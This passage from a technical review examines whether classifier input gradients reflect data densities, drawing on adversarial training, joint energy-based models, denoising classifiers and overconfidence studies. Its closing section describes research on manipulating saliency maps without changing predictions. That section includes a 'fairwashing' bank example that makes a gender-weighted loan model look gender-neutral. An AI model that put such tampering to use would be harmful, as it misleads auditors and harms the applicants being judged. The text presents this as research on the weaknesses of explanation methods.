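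The similarity measure is weaker evidence than the sensitivity measurements. LPIPS shows that two gradients look alike as pictures, but they can look alike without pointing in nearly the same direction. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues also compared the sum of all the classes' logit gradients with the score of all the data. Under the implied density, that score is the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients. The plain sum is ten times the gradient of the average logit, which the class probabilities do not determine at all. Its resemblance to the score more likely comes from image features that all the logits share. However, the trend was the same when the researchers compared a single class's logit gradient with the score from a diffusion model that receives the label.

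Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. They also did not have an ideal classifier's gradients, so they used the score instead, because both should lie along the data surface.

Classifier guidance can test input gradients without relying on how they look. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* describes a classifier trained on noisy ImageNet images, each altered by a small adversarial attack. Guiding a diffusion model with this classifier gave a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.85 (lower is better), compared with 2.97 for a classifier trained on noisy images without the attacks. In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the robust classifier's images 40.4% of the time and the other's 32.4%. The robust classifier also worked best at a guidance scale of 1, where exact gradients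 would give the class-conditional score, while the other worked best at 0.5.

These gains are modest, and the images varied slightly less. The gains must come from correcting the flaws of real networks, because a perfect classifier of noisy images already has the exact label gradient, and attacking its training images could only make it worse. Sahu and colleagues' theorem suggests how this could work, since a smoother classifier with the same loss has a better guarantee on its gradient.

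### Adversarial training as density fitting

Another group of explanations starts from the implied density. Grathwohl and colleagues remarked in 2019 that adversarial training resembles the training of energy-based models, in which a network outputs an energy, the negative of an unnormalised log density. Both methods use gradients to generate examples that strongly activate some output, then adjust the weights to reduce that activation.

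Under this reading, a classifier has a class energy, which is the negative logit of a class, and a marginal energy, which is the negative log-sum-exp of all the logits. The cross-entropy loss is the class energy of the correct label minus the marginal energy. An attack can therefore raise the loss by raising the correct label's class energy, lowering the marginal energy, or both.

*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tracked the class energy and the marginal energy during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The attacks raised the class energy of the images, and the parameter updates lowered it again. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training makes the class energy low and flat around real images, so that following the logit gradient leads towards them. The updates sometimes raised the marginal energy and sometimes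 lowered it.

They also computed Hyvärinen's objective for the trained networks, where lower values should mean a better match to the real scores. For the class densities, it was 6.97 for an ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. But a network with constant logits has no slopes or curvature and would get 0, and the true density would get a negative value. Both networks therefore match the real scores worse than a flat density does. The improvement shows that adversarial training made the energy flatter, but the network may not have learned where the photographs are.

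Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary training with strong enough Gaussian noise also lets a classifier generate recognisable ships, cars and birds. They call this noise a "blind" adversarial direction because it raises the energy less efficiently than an attack does. A simpler explanation for the generated images is that the classifier's label gradient approximates a difference of two denoisers, and stronger noise makes the classifier rely on larger shapes.

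Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, derive adversarial training from maximum likelihood. To raise the likelihood of images and labels under the implied density, one raises the logits of real examples and lowers those of samples x̂ from the model. They split the average update into two terms:

E[ ∇_θ f_y(x) − ∇_θ f_y(x̂) ] + E[ ∇_θ log p(y|x̂) ]

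If attacked images replace the samples x̂, the second term becomes the update used in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues argue that this substitution is reasonable because an attack, like Langevin sampling, includes a step that raises the implied density of the input. The attack also moves the input away from the correct class, starts from a real image and stays close to it, so it is a biased sampler. Ordinary training uses real images instead of x̂, which would explain why ordinary classifiers generate images poorly.

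However, adversarial training leaves out the first term, the only one that determines the density of the inputs. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the second term unchanged but changes the first by the parameter gradient of g(x) − g(x̂). TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty that keeps the class probabilities of clean and attacked images similar. This penalty also depends only on probabilities, so it cannot determine g either, although Wang and colleagues suggest that it supplies the missing term. The derivation therefore explains how adversarial training can improve the differences between class densities, but not how it could learn what all photographs have in common.

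### Measuring the energies of attacked images

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks aimed at any wrong label steeply lower an image's marginal energy in an ordinary network. The network's implied density is therefore higher for the attacked images than for the originals. If its logits were log densities of photographs, the attacked images would usually have the lower density. Beadini and Masi (2022) had seen a similar effect.

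Attacks that aim at a particular wrong label had the reverse effect, as expected from the formulas. An attack on the correct label moves the image up the gradient of the log-sum-exp, while an attack towards a particular wrong label moves it down that gradient. The change in implied density therefore depends on the attacker's objective, even when both attacks change the image by the same small amount.

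Mirza and colleagues also compared leading robust classifiers and found that the more robust ones had a smaller difference in marginal energy between real and attacked images. Once adversarial training began to overfit, this difference grew sharply again.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added generated images to the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the average energy difference between a clean image and its attacked version was 10.18 for an ordinary network and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one. For a network trained with Grathwohl and colleagues' method, which explicitly fits the density, the difference was 5.93. But that network's generated images had energies much closer to those of real images than the adversarially trained network's did.

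This is evidence against the strong form of the density explanation. Adversarial training makes the implied density nearly constant in a small neighbourhood of each real image. This goes with robustness almost by definition, since a change that hardly affects the logits will hardly affect the decision. But adversarial training does not ensure that the density is right further from real images, where a sampler has to go. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* also reports that robust classifiers have difficulty generating images that are both good and varied.

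### From aligned gradients to robustness

Ganz and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether training a network to have aligned gradients makes it robust. They added a term to the cross-entropy loss that rewards each logit gradient for pointing in a given target direction:

λ Σ_i [1 − cos(∇f_i(x), t_i(x))]

where t_i(x) is the target for class i and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The network never sees an altered image during training. The cosine also ignores the length of the gradient, so the term does not directly reward small gradients, which were already known to help against attacks.

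Ganz and colleagues took some of their targets from diffusion models, but others were much cruder. One pointed from the image x to a single training image of the class, and another to the average of all the class's training images. They found that networks with aligned gradients were substantially more robust than ordinary ones on several datasets and architectures, and that better alignment went with more robustness. The method did about as well as adversarial training, and better when training data were scarce. Adding it to adversarial training and to TRADES improved robustness by up to 2.24% and 5.25%, respectively.

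The crude targets show that such alignment depends little on the density of photographs. If a logit gradient equals r_i − x, where r_i is the average image of class i, the logit must be −½‖x − r_i‖² plus a constant. This is Bridle's network with one Gaussian per class. Its gradients point from every image towards something that looks like the class, even though its samples would be blurry averages with added pixel noise.

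Both kinds of explanation fit this result. A model's gradients lie along the data surface exactly when it has off-manifold robustness, whatever the gradients' length. The energy-based explanations also link smoother class energies to robustness. Choosing between the two kinds of explanation requires cases where their predictions differ.

### Where the explanations disagree

Adding a second coordinate to the running example shows one way the label gradient and the score differ. Suppose this coordinate is zero for every clean input, so the data surface is a line, and both coordinates receive noise with σ = 1. At the noisy input (0, 3), the score of the positive class is (1, −3). Its second component points back to the line because noisy inputs become rarer farther from it. The label gradient is (1, 0) because distance from the line is unrelated to the class.

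Moving an image off the surface therefore doesn't change an ideal classifier's probabilities, but it steeply lowers the log density of the image's class. If robust training turned the logits into log densities of photographs, they would be very sensitive to changes perpendicular to the surface, and the logit gradient at a noisy photograph would point back towards the clean one. If robust training only makes the network insensitive to these changes, the logit gradient has no component towards the surface. The two cases look alike at a clean photograph, because that component is zero on the surface in both.

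In Srinivas and Fleuret's comparison of noisy and clean images, both the gradient-norm penalty and score matching reduced the ordinary network's tendency to favour the noisy copies. But a network that was merely insensitive to noise would also show a weaker tendency, because its logits would hardly change. A density of photographs would have to fall sharply as noise increases.

The explanations also predict different gradients when an image contains a distractor, such as a letter beside an MNIST digit. The score of such an image includes the letter, because an image with a damaged letter is improbable whatever the digit. A logit gradient that equals the class score should therefore show the letter, while a gradient confined to the signal should not. The sensitivity test can't distinguish these explanations if it measures changes in class probabilities, because a perfect model of both digit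 and letter would also keep its probabilities when noise damages the letter. The logit gradients are better evidence. Srinivas and colleagues describe the robust network's logit gradients as perceptually aligned and treat this as evidence for the signal explanation.

The two groups disagree less clearly about how much robustness is best. Zhu and colleagues associate a flatter energy with better images, which suggests that more robustness should keep helping. Srinivas and colleagues found a peak, after which both accuracy and similarity to the score declined. An energy-based explanation can allow for the peak, because a completely flat energy has no gradient to follow. But it doesn't explain why similarity would start falling at the point where the network becomes insensitive along the data surface.

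## Training one network to classify and to model the data

Neither ordinary nor adversarial training determines the function that all the logits share, so neither determines the density of the inputs. Adding a second term to the loss can determine both. Researchers have tried terms that compare real images with samples the network generates, and terms that train the network's input gradient to denoise images.

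### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier's implied density along with its class probabilities and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The loss for an image x with label y is

−log p(x, y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x)

The first term is the cross-entropy. The second contains the log-sum-exp of the logits, LSE(x), and the constant log Z, which nobody can compute. The derivative of log Z with respect to the network's parameters θ, however, is an average over the model's own density. For samples x̂ from that density,

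∇_θ log p(x) = ∇_θ LSE(x) − E[∇_θ LSE(x̂)]

Each training update raises the log-sum-exp of the logits for real images and lowers it for generated ones. These effects cancel on average once real and generated images have the same distribution. Adding a function g(x) to every logit now changes the loss, so the logits can no longer be shifted freely in this way.

The samples come from an inner loop that runs before every update:

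1. Take a batch of images from a store of 10,000 earlier samples, and replace each with random noise with a probability of 5%.
2. Change each image 20 times by x̂ ← x̂ + ∇LSE(x̂) + 0.01ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise.
3. Update the network to lower the cross-entropy plus LSE(x̂) − LSE(x).
4. Return the changed images to the store.

Because of the store, an image goes through about 400 steps on average before a restart. Each step takes about as much computation as one update of an ordinary classifier. The samples are approximate, but the error affects only the density term because the cross-entropy needs no samples. When Grathwohl and colleagues fitted p(x|y) instead, accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%.

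The loop also adds far too little noise. Langevin sampling with steps of this size requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, enough to overwhelm the gradient. The loop uses 0.01, and at that noise level a long chain of small steps would sample from the implied density raised to the power of 20,000. If training made those samples match the photographs, the log-sum-exp would be 20,000 times too flat to be their log density. Its gradient would point in the right direction but be too small by the same factor. The logit gradient adds this to a full-size label gradient, so it would not be the score of a class. Real chains are too short for this calculation to hold exactly, but it shows that successful training need not turn logits into log densities.

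### Why training diverges

Training is stable only while real and generated images have similar log-sum-exp values. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the store occasionally supplies an image with a much lower value, below even that of fresh noise. Its parameter gradient is orders of magnitude larger than those of other images, which makes the network diverge. Clipping the gradients or ignoring unusual images either failed to prevent this or harmed the results. Lower learning rates and longer sampling helped but slowed training. The researchers often restarted from a saved network with a different random seed.

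Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, repeated the experiment with 40 sampling steps from the start. Accuracy reached 92.88%, almost exactly the original figure, but all four training runs, two of them with a modified sampler, collapsed after 115 to 132 passes through the data. In the two runs with logs of the collapse, the average log-sum-exp of generated images fell from about 0.3 to about −38, while that of real images fell only to about −1. This is consistent with the explanation that a bad stored image caused the collapse, but Knopov did not record individual images and so could not confirm it.

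### Accuracy, samples and calibration

The original JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the difference comes from leaving out batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features using the other images in the batch. That change alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%.

The generated images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 38.4, while a score-based model of the time reached 25.3 (lower is better). Their Inception Score of 8.76 was close to that model's 8.91, but Grathwohl and colleagues computed it on only the 10% of samples that the network classified most confidently. Without this selection, the score was about 7.8.

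The clearest benefit was calibration: when a calibrated classifier's confidence is 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. To measure this, Grathwohl and colleagues sorted predictions into 20 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network with 74.2% accuracy was badly overconfident, while the JEM, with 72.2% accuracy, was almost perfectly calibrated.

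The label gradient changed too. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and followed this gradient until each network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary network's images were still unstructured noise at that point, whereas the JEM's had visible parts of cars.

### Adding adversarial training

Later work made JEMs easier to train. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, started the sampling chains from a distribution fitted to the training images rather than from noise, which also let them restore batch normalisation. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) reports that training the classifier on adversarial images makes a JEM more stable.

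Jiang and colleagues combined JEM training with adversarial training in a method called EB-JDAT. They add two terms to the JEM's sampling term. The first is cross-entropy on attacked images, and the second compares each image with a nearby version. They use a five-step attack to search for the nearby version with the lowest implied density, and the update then reduces the difference in log density between that version and the original.

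The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. SADA-JEM is a later variant of JEM++.

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fréchet Inception Distance | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 | 8.76 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 | 8.29 |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 | 8.07 |
| EB-JDAT, built on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | 7.66 |
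| EB-JDAT, built on SADA-JEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 | 8.05 |

The most robust ordinary adversarial training method in the comparison, without extra generated data, reached 87.74% accuracy and 55.52% robust accuracy. EB-JDAT does better on both measures, but its images are worse than those of the SADA-JEM model it builds on. On CIFAR-100, the best version of EB-JDAT reached 68.35% accuracy and 35.63% robust accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, the version built on JEM++ reached 63.02% accuracy and 32.40% robust accuracy.

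Jiang and colleagues also removed terms one at a time from the version built on JEM++. With only the cross-entropy on attacked images, the Fréchet distance was 173.5 and training collapsed at epoch 41. Adding the comparison of neighbouring images lowered the distance to 42.6, and adding the sampling term lowered it slightly more, to 39.7. So most of the gain came from a term that flattens the density around each photograph. A true density of photographs would instead fall when an attack adds unnatural patterns.

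The score also depends heavily on the starting images. In the same comparison, an earlier robust classifier by Mirza and colleagues had a Fréchet distance of 30.74 with one kind of starting image and 177.92 with another. Samples from a density should not depend on where the chain started, so this difference means that a good score can be due largely to the starting distribution.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, replaced Langevin sampling with a bounded climb without noise to generate the comparison images. Knopov gives their Fréchet distance on CIFAR-10 as about 9. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Yin and colleagues report images comparable to those from a strong autoregressive generator and better than those from two well-known diffusion models. Classifiers trained this way can therefore be good generators. But climbing without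 noise leads to peaks, so the training mainly tests where the climbs end. It gives much less information about how probable one realistic image is compared with another.

### Classifying forwards and denoising backwards

Thiry and Guth avoid sampling during training. In their joint model of noisy images and labels, the term for the images is a quadratic function of the network's features h(x), with its own weights w:

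log p(x, i) = log p(i|x) − ½(w·h(x))² − log Z

The last two terms make up log p(x), so by the Tweedie-Miyasawa identity the denoised image is

D(x) = x − σ² (w·h(x)) ∇(w·h(x))

A forward pass through the network gives the class probabilities and w·h(x), and a backward pass gives the gradient needed for denoising. For the noisy positive class of the running example, w·h(x) = (x − 2)/√2 gives the right density. At x = 3, denoising gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, as before. In principle, the quadratic form can represent any density that has an upper limit, and blurring with Gaussian noise always gives the density one.

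The training loss is

E[ −log p(y|x) + ‖σ∇ log p(x) + ε‖² ]

The second term is the squared denoising error divided by σ². Thiry and Guth needed no weight to balance the two terms, but they computed them on different images. For classification, they blended pairs of photographs, which improves accuracy, and used noise levels up to 20 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For denoising, they used unblended photographs and noise levels up to 100. They acknowledge that this difference contradicts the assumption of a single joint distribution.

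The network, GradResNet, is an 18-layer ResNet altered so that its backward pass resembles a denoising network. Replacing its smooth activation functions with ReLU, which has a corner at zero, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 92.0% and increased the squared denoising error at the strongest noise tested roughly sixfold. This fits Sahu and colleagues' argument that accurate gradients require a smooth classifier.

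The table shows denoising quality in decibels. Ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | σ = 15 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet, classification only | 96.5% | – | – | – |
| GradResNet, classification only | 96.1% | – | – | – |
| GradResNet, denoising only | – | 32.21 | 29.28 | 25.51 |
| GradResNet, both | 96.3% | 31.90 | 29.00 | 25.25 |
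| DRUNet, a standard denoiser | – | 32.12 | 29.20 | 25.52 |

Learning to denoise raised GradResNet's accuracy by 0.2 points, while learning to classify lowered its denoising quality by about 0.3 decibels. Joint training took 1.3 hours, compared with 36 hours for the original JEM, although the networks differ in size. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the joint network was 68.6% accurate, compared with 69.8% for a standard ResNet, and took about twice as long to train. Its denoising quality on these photographs was 34.59, 31.94 and 27.17 decibels at the three noise levels.

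The joint network was more robust to adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary ResNet but less robust than the JEM. Its samples were worse than those of standard diffusion models, even though its average denoising error was close to that of a good denoiser. Thiry and Guth suspect that the architecture is the cause, since a related network designed like a typical denoiser generated competitive images.

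### Does modelling the inputs help classification?

A classifier trained only on labels is called discriminative, and one trained on the joint density of inputs and labels is called generative. Thiry and Guth compare how quickly the two learn when they use the same family of models. For n training examples, the expected divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities is approximately

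b + v/(2n)

The bias b is the error that remains with unlimited data, and the variance v determines how many examples are needed to get close to that error. Discriminative training never has a larger bias than generative training, because it picks the model with the best label probabilities and ignores errors in p(x). But if the model family contains the true distribution, both biases are zero. The discriminative variance then equals the number of parameters, and the generative variance is no larger, because generative training also uses the information that the inputs carry about the parameters.

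In the clean version of the running example, suppose we know that the classes are Gaussians with means ±m and variance 1, and we have to estimate m, whose true value is 2. Each labelled example provides Fisher information of 1 about m in generative training, but only about 0.022 in discriminative training. Discriminative training therefore needs roughly 46 times as many examples for the same accuracy. An input at 3, for example, is good evidence of where the class mean lies, but discriminative training learns little from it because its label is already almost certain.

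If added noise raises the true variance to 2 while the model assumes 1, discriminative training still gets every label probability right by setting m to 1. Generative training finds the actual means of ±2 and becomes overconfident. At x = 1, it gives the positive label a probability of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.88, and more data will not fix this.

Thiry and Guth expect deep networks to be in the first situation, because they are flexible enough to have little bias but have very many parameters. The evidence is mixed. Thiry and Guth found only a small gain in accuracy. Grathwohl and colleagues trained with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, where lower variance should matter most, and the JEM reached 74.9% accuracy compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. Giving the JEM the remaining images without labels improved its calibration but not its accuracy. The JEM's unreliable sampler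 may be the cause, and the formula holds only for large n.

### Varying the weight of the density term

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) used JEMs to test which kind of training makes a network's vision more like a person's. Earlier comparisons used generative and discriminative models with different architectures. They varied only the weight α of the density term, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure density modelling, in steps of 0.1. Before weighting, they rescaled the density term so that its parameter gradient had the same length as that of the classification term.

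They compared the networks with people on six tests and report the best match at an intermediate weight on every one.

| Comparison with people | Best weight α |
|---|---|
| Parts of a photograph that people find informative | 0.3 |
| Ratings of how glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 |
| Spread of people's labels for ambiguous photographs | 0.8 |
| Errors on altered photographs | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
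| Use of shape instead of texture | about 0.5 to 0.6 |

The test in the last row uses images that combine, for example, the outline of one animal with the texture of another. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. The networks' preference for shape rose steadily with α, to nearly 70%, rather than peaking at an intermediate value. The network with α = 1 had never learned the labels, so it could not compete on this test or on the tests of label spread and errors. Its poor results on those other tests are therefore little evidence about density modelling.

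The gloss and patch tests are fairer because they use the network's internal features. In the gloss test, pure classification beat pure density modelling, and the network with α = 0.5 beat both. It also beat the generative model whose success in an earlier study had suggested that people learn gloss without labels. In the patch test, the network with α = 0.6 agreed best with people about which of two patches was closer to an original. It scored 57.5% on detecting barely visible changes, just below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%. Most of these results come from two training runs per value of α.

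In the test of informative regions, Chang Ortega and colleagues derived their maps from the input gradient of the log density. The maps were diffuse at α = 0 and concentrated on the object at α = 0.3. Part of this difference may arise because classification alone doesn't determine that gradient, since adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The ImageNet networks also took compressed image codes from a separate autoencoder as input, and the maps passed through its decoder, which may have added some of the structure.

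Langevin steps on the conflicting images also increased the preference for shape in networks with α of at least 0.3, but hardly changed it at α = 0. The density term had evidently made images with coherent shapes more probable.

### Reading the gradients of a jointly trained network

Adding a density term to training lets researchers check the input gradient against data, for example by measuring its denoising error on new photographs. But the density they check is that of a newly trained network, which may behave differently from an ordinary classifier. If an ordinary classifier relies on yellow grass to recognise zebras, a JEM trained on the same photographs may not. The differences in calibration, robustness and use of shape show that the density term changes how a network makes decisions, even when its accuracy stays about the same.

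Joint training also makes a network represent features that its decisions may not need. A good model of zebra photographs has to generate the grass, whether or not the grass affects the label. Yellow grass in a sample is therefore evidence about the training photographs, but checking whether the classifier uses the grass requires the label gradient.

Some features of the samples come from the training procedure. Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that images in the store almost always looked like frogs soon after a restart and like cars after many steps. The 100 generated images with the highest implied density under their JEM were cars, although CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. The high density of cars may therefore reflect the length of the sampling chains more than the training photographs.

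One can study an existing classifier without retraining it by taking the missing density from a separate model. Classifier guidance does this by adding a diffusion model's score to the classifier's label gradient. The label gradient still comes from the original classifier, but the information about what all photographs have in common comes from the diffusion model.

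## Where the implied density fails: confident regions, inputs far from the data, and altered gradients

Classifier guidance and sampling use gradients at many inputs unlike anything in a test set. Even a classifier that labels every test photograph correctly can have gradients at those inputs that reveal nothing about the data. This can happen because the classifier already assigns one label a probability near 1, because the input is far from any photograph, or because someone has altered the network.

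### Where the classifier is certain

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, u = f_1 − f_2. The probability of the first class is the sigmoid of u,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

and differentiating its logarithm gives the label gradient:

∇ log p = (1 − p) ∇u

The factor 1 − p is 0.12 at u = 2, 0.000045 at u = 10 and 0.000000002 at u = 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to 1 once u exceeds about 17, so a program that computes 1 − p from the rounded value returns a gradient of exactly zero.

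Even a perfect classifier can have gradients that don't reveal the data density. Suppose that all positive inputs lie between 1 and 3 and all negative inputs between −3 and −1. A perfect classifier gives the positive label a probability of one for every input between 1 and 3, whether the positive inputs are spread evenly over that interval or concentrated at one end. Its label gradient there is zero in both cases, so the density can't be recovered from it.

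Dividing the label gradient by 1 − p gives ∇u, the gradient of the log odds, which need not vanish. But when classes do not overlap, the true log odds are infinite, so ∇u has no correct value. Training also has little influence on ∇u, because the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to u is −(1 − p), which vanishes too. Srinivas and Fleuret add that randomness in training can easily outweigh the tiny label gradients at confident inputs, even in a smooth network. The logit gradient usually stays large, but shift freedom makes it unreliable as well.

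Adding noise to the training inputs makes the classes overlap. Suppose the clean positive and negative inputs are at 1 and −1 in one case, and at 3 and −3 in another. The same classifier can label the clean inputs perfectly in both cases. With noise of σ = 1, the label gradient at x = 1 is 0.24 in the first case and 0.015 in the second, so it depends on where the data lie.

The theorem of Sahu and colleagues supports this remedy for smooth classifiers, but not for those whose probabilities have small, rapid fluctuations as the input changes. Even for smooth classifiers, it limits only the average size of the gradient error, so the error can still be large relative to the true gradient. Where the true gradient is 0.001, an error of 0.01 hardly affects the average but can reverse the gradient's direction. Stronger noise makes the gradient larger at such inputs but removes fine detail from the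 image.

### Far from the training data

An ideal classifier divides the density of each class by the sum of the densities of all classes. If the data lie on a surface, these densities are all zero away from it, so the ratio is zero divided by zero and, as Srinivas and colleagues note, the ideal classifier is undefined there. A trained network still returns a probability, which depends on its architecture and on how it extrapolates from the training data.

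Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what happens in networks that use the ReLU activation function. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear within each. A straight ray from the origin can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits along the ray are

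f_k(αx) = α v_k·x + a_k

where α is the distance along the ray in multiples of x, and v_k and a_k are the slope and offset of class k in that region. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, and its probability approaches one. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

The logits can also grow without limit, as in the earlier example with logits +x and −x. That classifier's implied density is proportional to e^x + e^(−x), whose integral from −L to L is 2(e^L − e^(−L)). This is about 44,000 for L = 10 and 970 million for L = 20. However large L is, about 63% of the total lies within one unit of either end.

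A ReLU network's implied density has a finite integral only if every logit eventually falls along every ray. The cross-entropy loss does not encourage this, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged.

Overconfidence and an infinite integral often occur together, but neither implies the other, because confidence depends on the differences between the logits and the integral depends on their overall level. The third row below describes a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that its class probabilities become equal far from the data.

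| Logits for two classes | Higher class probability far from the data | Integral of the implied density |
|---|---|---|
| x and −x | Approaches 1 | Infinite |
| x − x²/4 and −x − x²/4 | Approaches 1 | Finite |
| Sums of Gaussian bumps | Approaches 1/2 | Infinite |

The second row has the running example's correct log densities, up to a constant, so near-certainty far from the data is sometimes right. In the third row, all the logits approach zero, so the implied density flattens instead of falling.

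### Overconfidence on images

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the data. Within that range, the implied density of any continuous network has a finite integral, and the theorem about rays does not directly apply. Hein and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers experimentally.

Hein and colleagues compared ordinary training with two remedies. One adds noise images to each training batch and penalises confident predictions on them. The other searches near each noise image for the version that gets the most confident prediction, and penalises that prediction. They made the noise images by blurring random pixels or shuffled photographs. The table gives the average probability of the most likely class for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where complete uncertainty would be 0.1.

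| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The remedies did not increase the classification error. Resisting deliberately altered noise required searching for the worst nearby image. Neither remedy helped with CIFAR-100 photographs of unfamiliar objects, which look much more like the training photographs than noise does.

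Hein and colleagues also multiplied random noise by increasing factors until each classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and 45.3 for the one trained on the worst nearby noise. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the ordinary classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, compared with 3.4% for the noise-trained classifier. The same training was less effective for a classifier of house numbers, which was still more than 95% confident on 50.2% of the clipped images.

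Even where these remedies work, they do not correct the implied density. A classifier is completely uncertain about a noise image when all its logits are equal, but those logits could all be 50, which would give the image a very high implied density.

### Noisy images with a higher density than real ones

The implied density can be wrong close to photographs too. In Srinivas and Fleuret's test on CIFAR-100, an ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. They averaged the ratio of the two densities over the dataset, and a short calculation shows why an average above one is wrong. For the true density of a class and any fixed noise η, averaging over real images x gives

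E[ p(x + η|i) / p(x|i) ] = ∫ p(x|i) [ p(x + η|i) / p(x|i) ] dx ≤ 1

Averaging the ratio p(x + η|i)/p(x|i) over inputs drawn from p(x|i) cancels the denominator. This leaves the integral of p(x + η|i) over the inputs where p(x|i) is positive, which cannot exceed one. So apart from sampling error, an average above one means that the implied density is not the true density.

Steep slopes in random directions can produce this result even if the network does not generally assign higher density to noisy images. If the logit is linear around an image and its gradient has length G, half of the noisy copies have a lower density than the original. But the average ratio of noisy to original density is exp(σ²G²/2), which is 7.4 when σG = 2, because the copies whose density rises dominate the average.

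This helps explain why penalizing the gradient's length improved the ratio about as much as score matching did, while anti-score-matching made the density rise even more steeply with noise. The penalty and score matching both reduce accuracy somewhat, but Srinivas and Fleuret recommend them to anyone who must use logit gradients and advise everyone else to avoid logit gradients.

The density term of a joint energy-based model corrects the density only in regions the sampler visits during training, so it cannot guarantee that the density has a finite integral over an unbounded input space.

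Adding noise also helps, because noisy data have a positive density everywhere, so the ideal classifier is defined everywhere. Srinivas and colleagues use a blurred data distribution for this reason. But a trained classifier may not match the ideal one at inputs unlike its training examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.1 almost always has a length close to 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A classifier trained only at that noise level sees almost no examples much closer to a photograph than that, or much farther away. Training at many noise levels provides examples at other distances, but drawings and blurred noise remain unfamiliar.

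### Changing gradients without changing predictions

Anyone who controls a network can change its logit gradients without changing any class probability by adding the same function of the input to every logit. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that brief further training can similarly alter maps of important pixels. They trained three standard ImageNet networks further with an added loss term that rewarded misleading maps, such as ones that always highlight the image's border.

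The altered maps also appeared across the validation set. Top-1 accuracy typically fell by about two percentage points. For a ResNet-50, it fell from 76.1% to between 73.0% and 75.9%, depending on the manipulation. In a harder test, Heo and colleagues swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. With one mapping method, the swap worked on about 95% of test images for a VGG19 but almost never for a DenseNet-121.

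To check whether the way the network made its decisions had changed, they removed pixels in the order given by each map. The original map predicted the manipulated network's behaviour as well as it had predicted the original network's, while the altered map predicted it worse than a random order did. The manipulated network evidently still used much the same pixels.

Robust classifiers can be manipulated this way too. Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet-50 while continuing its adversarial training, and it kept its accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Gradients that look like the object in the picture therefore don't rule out tampering with the network.

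If the data lie on a smooth surface, a network's outputs on the data determine its gradient only along that surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that one can choose the perpendicular part freely without changing any of those outputs. Since most directions in pixel space are perpendicular to the surface, this is enough to make the gradient closely resemble almost any picture.

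Their simplest example is a bank whose loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income. It can then add 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the logit. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient goes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look irrelevant.

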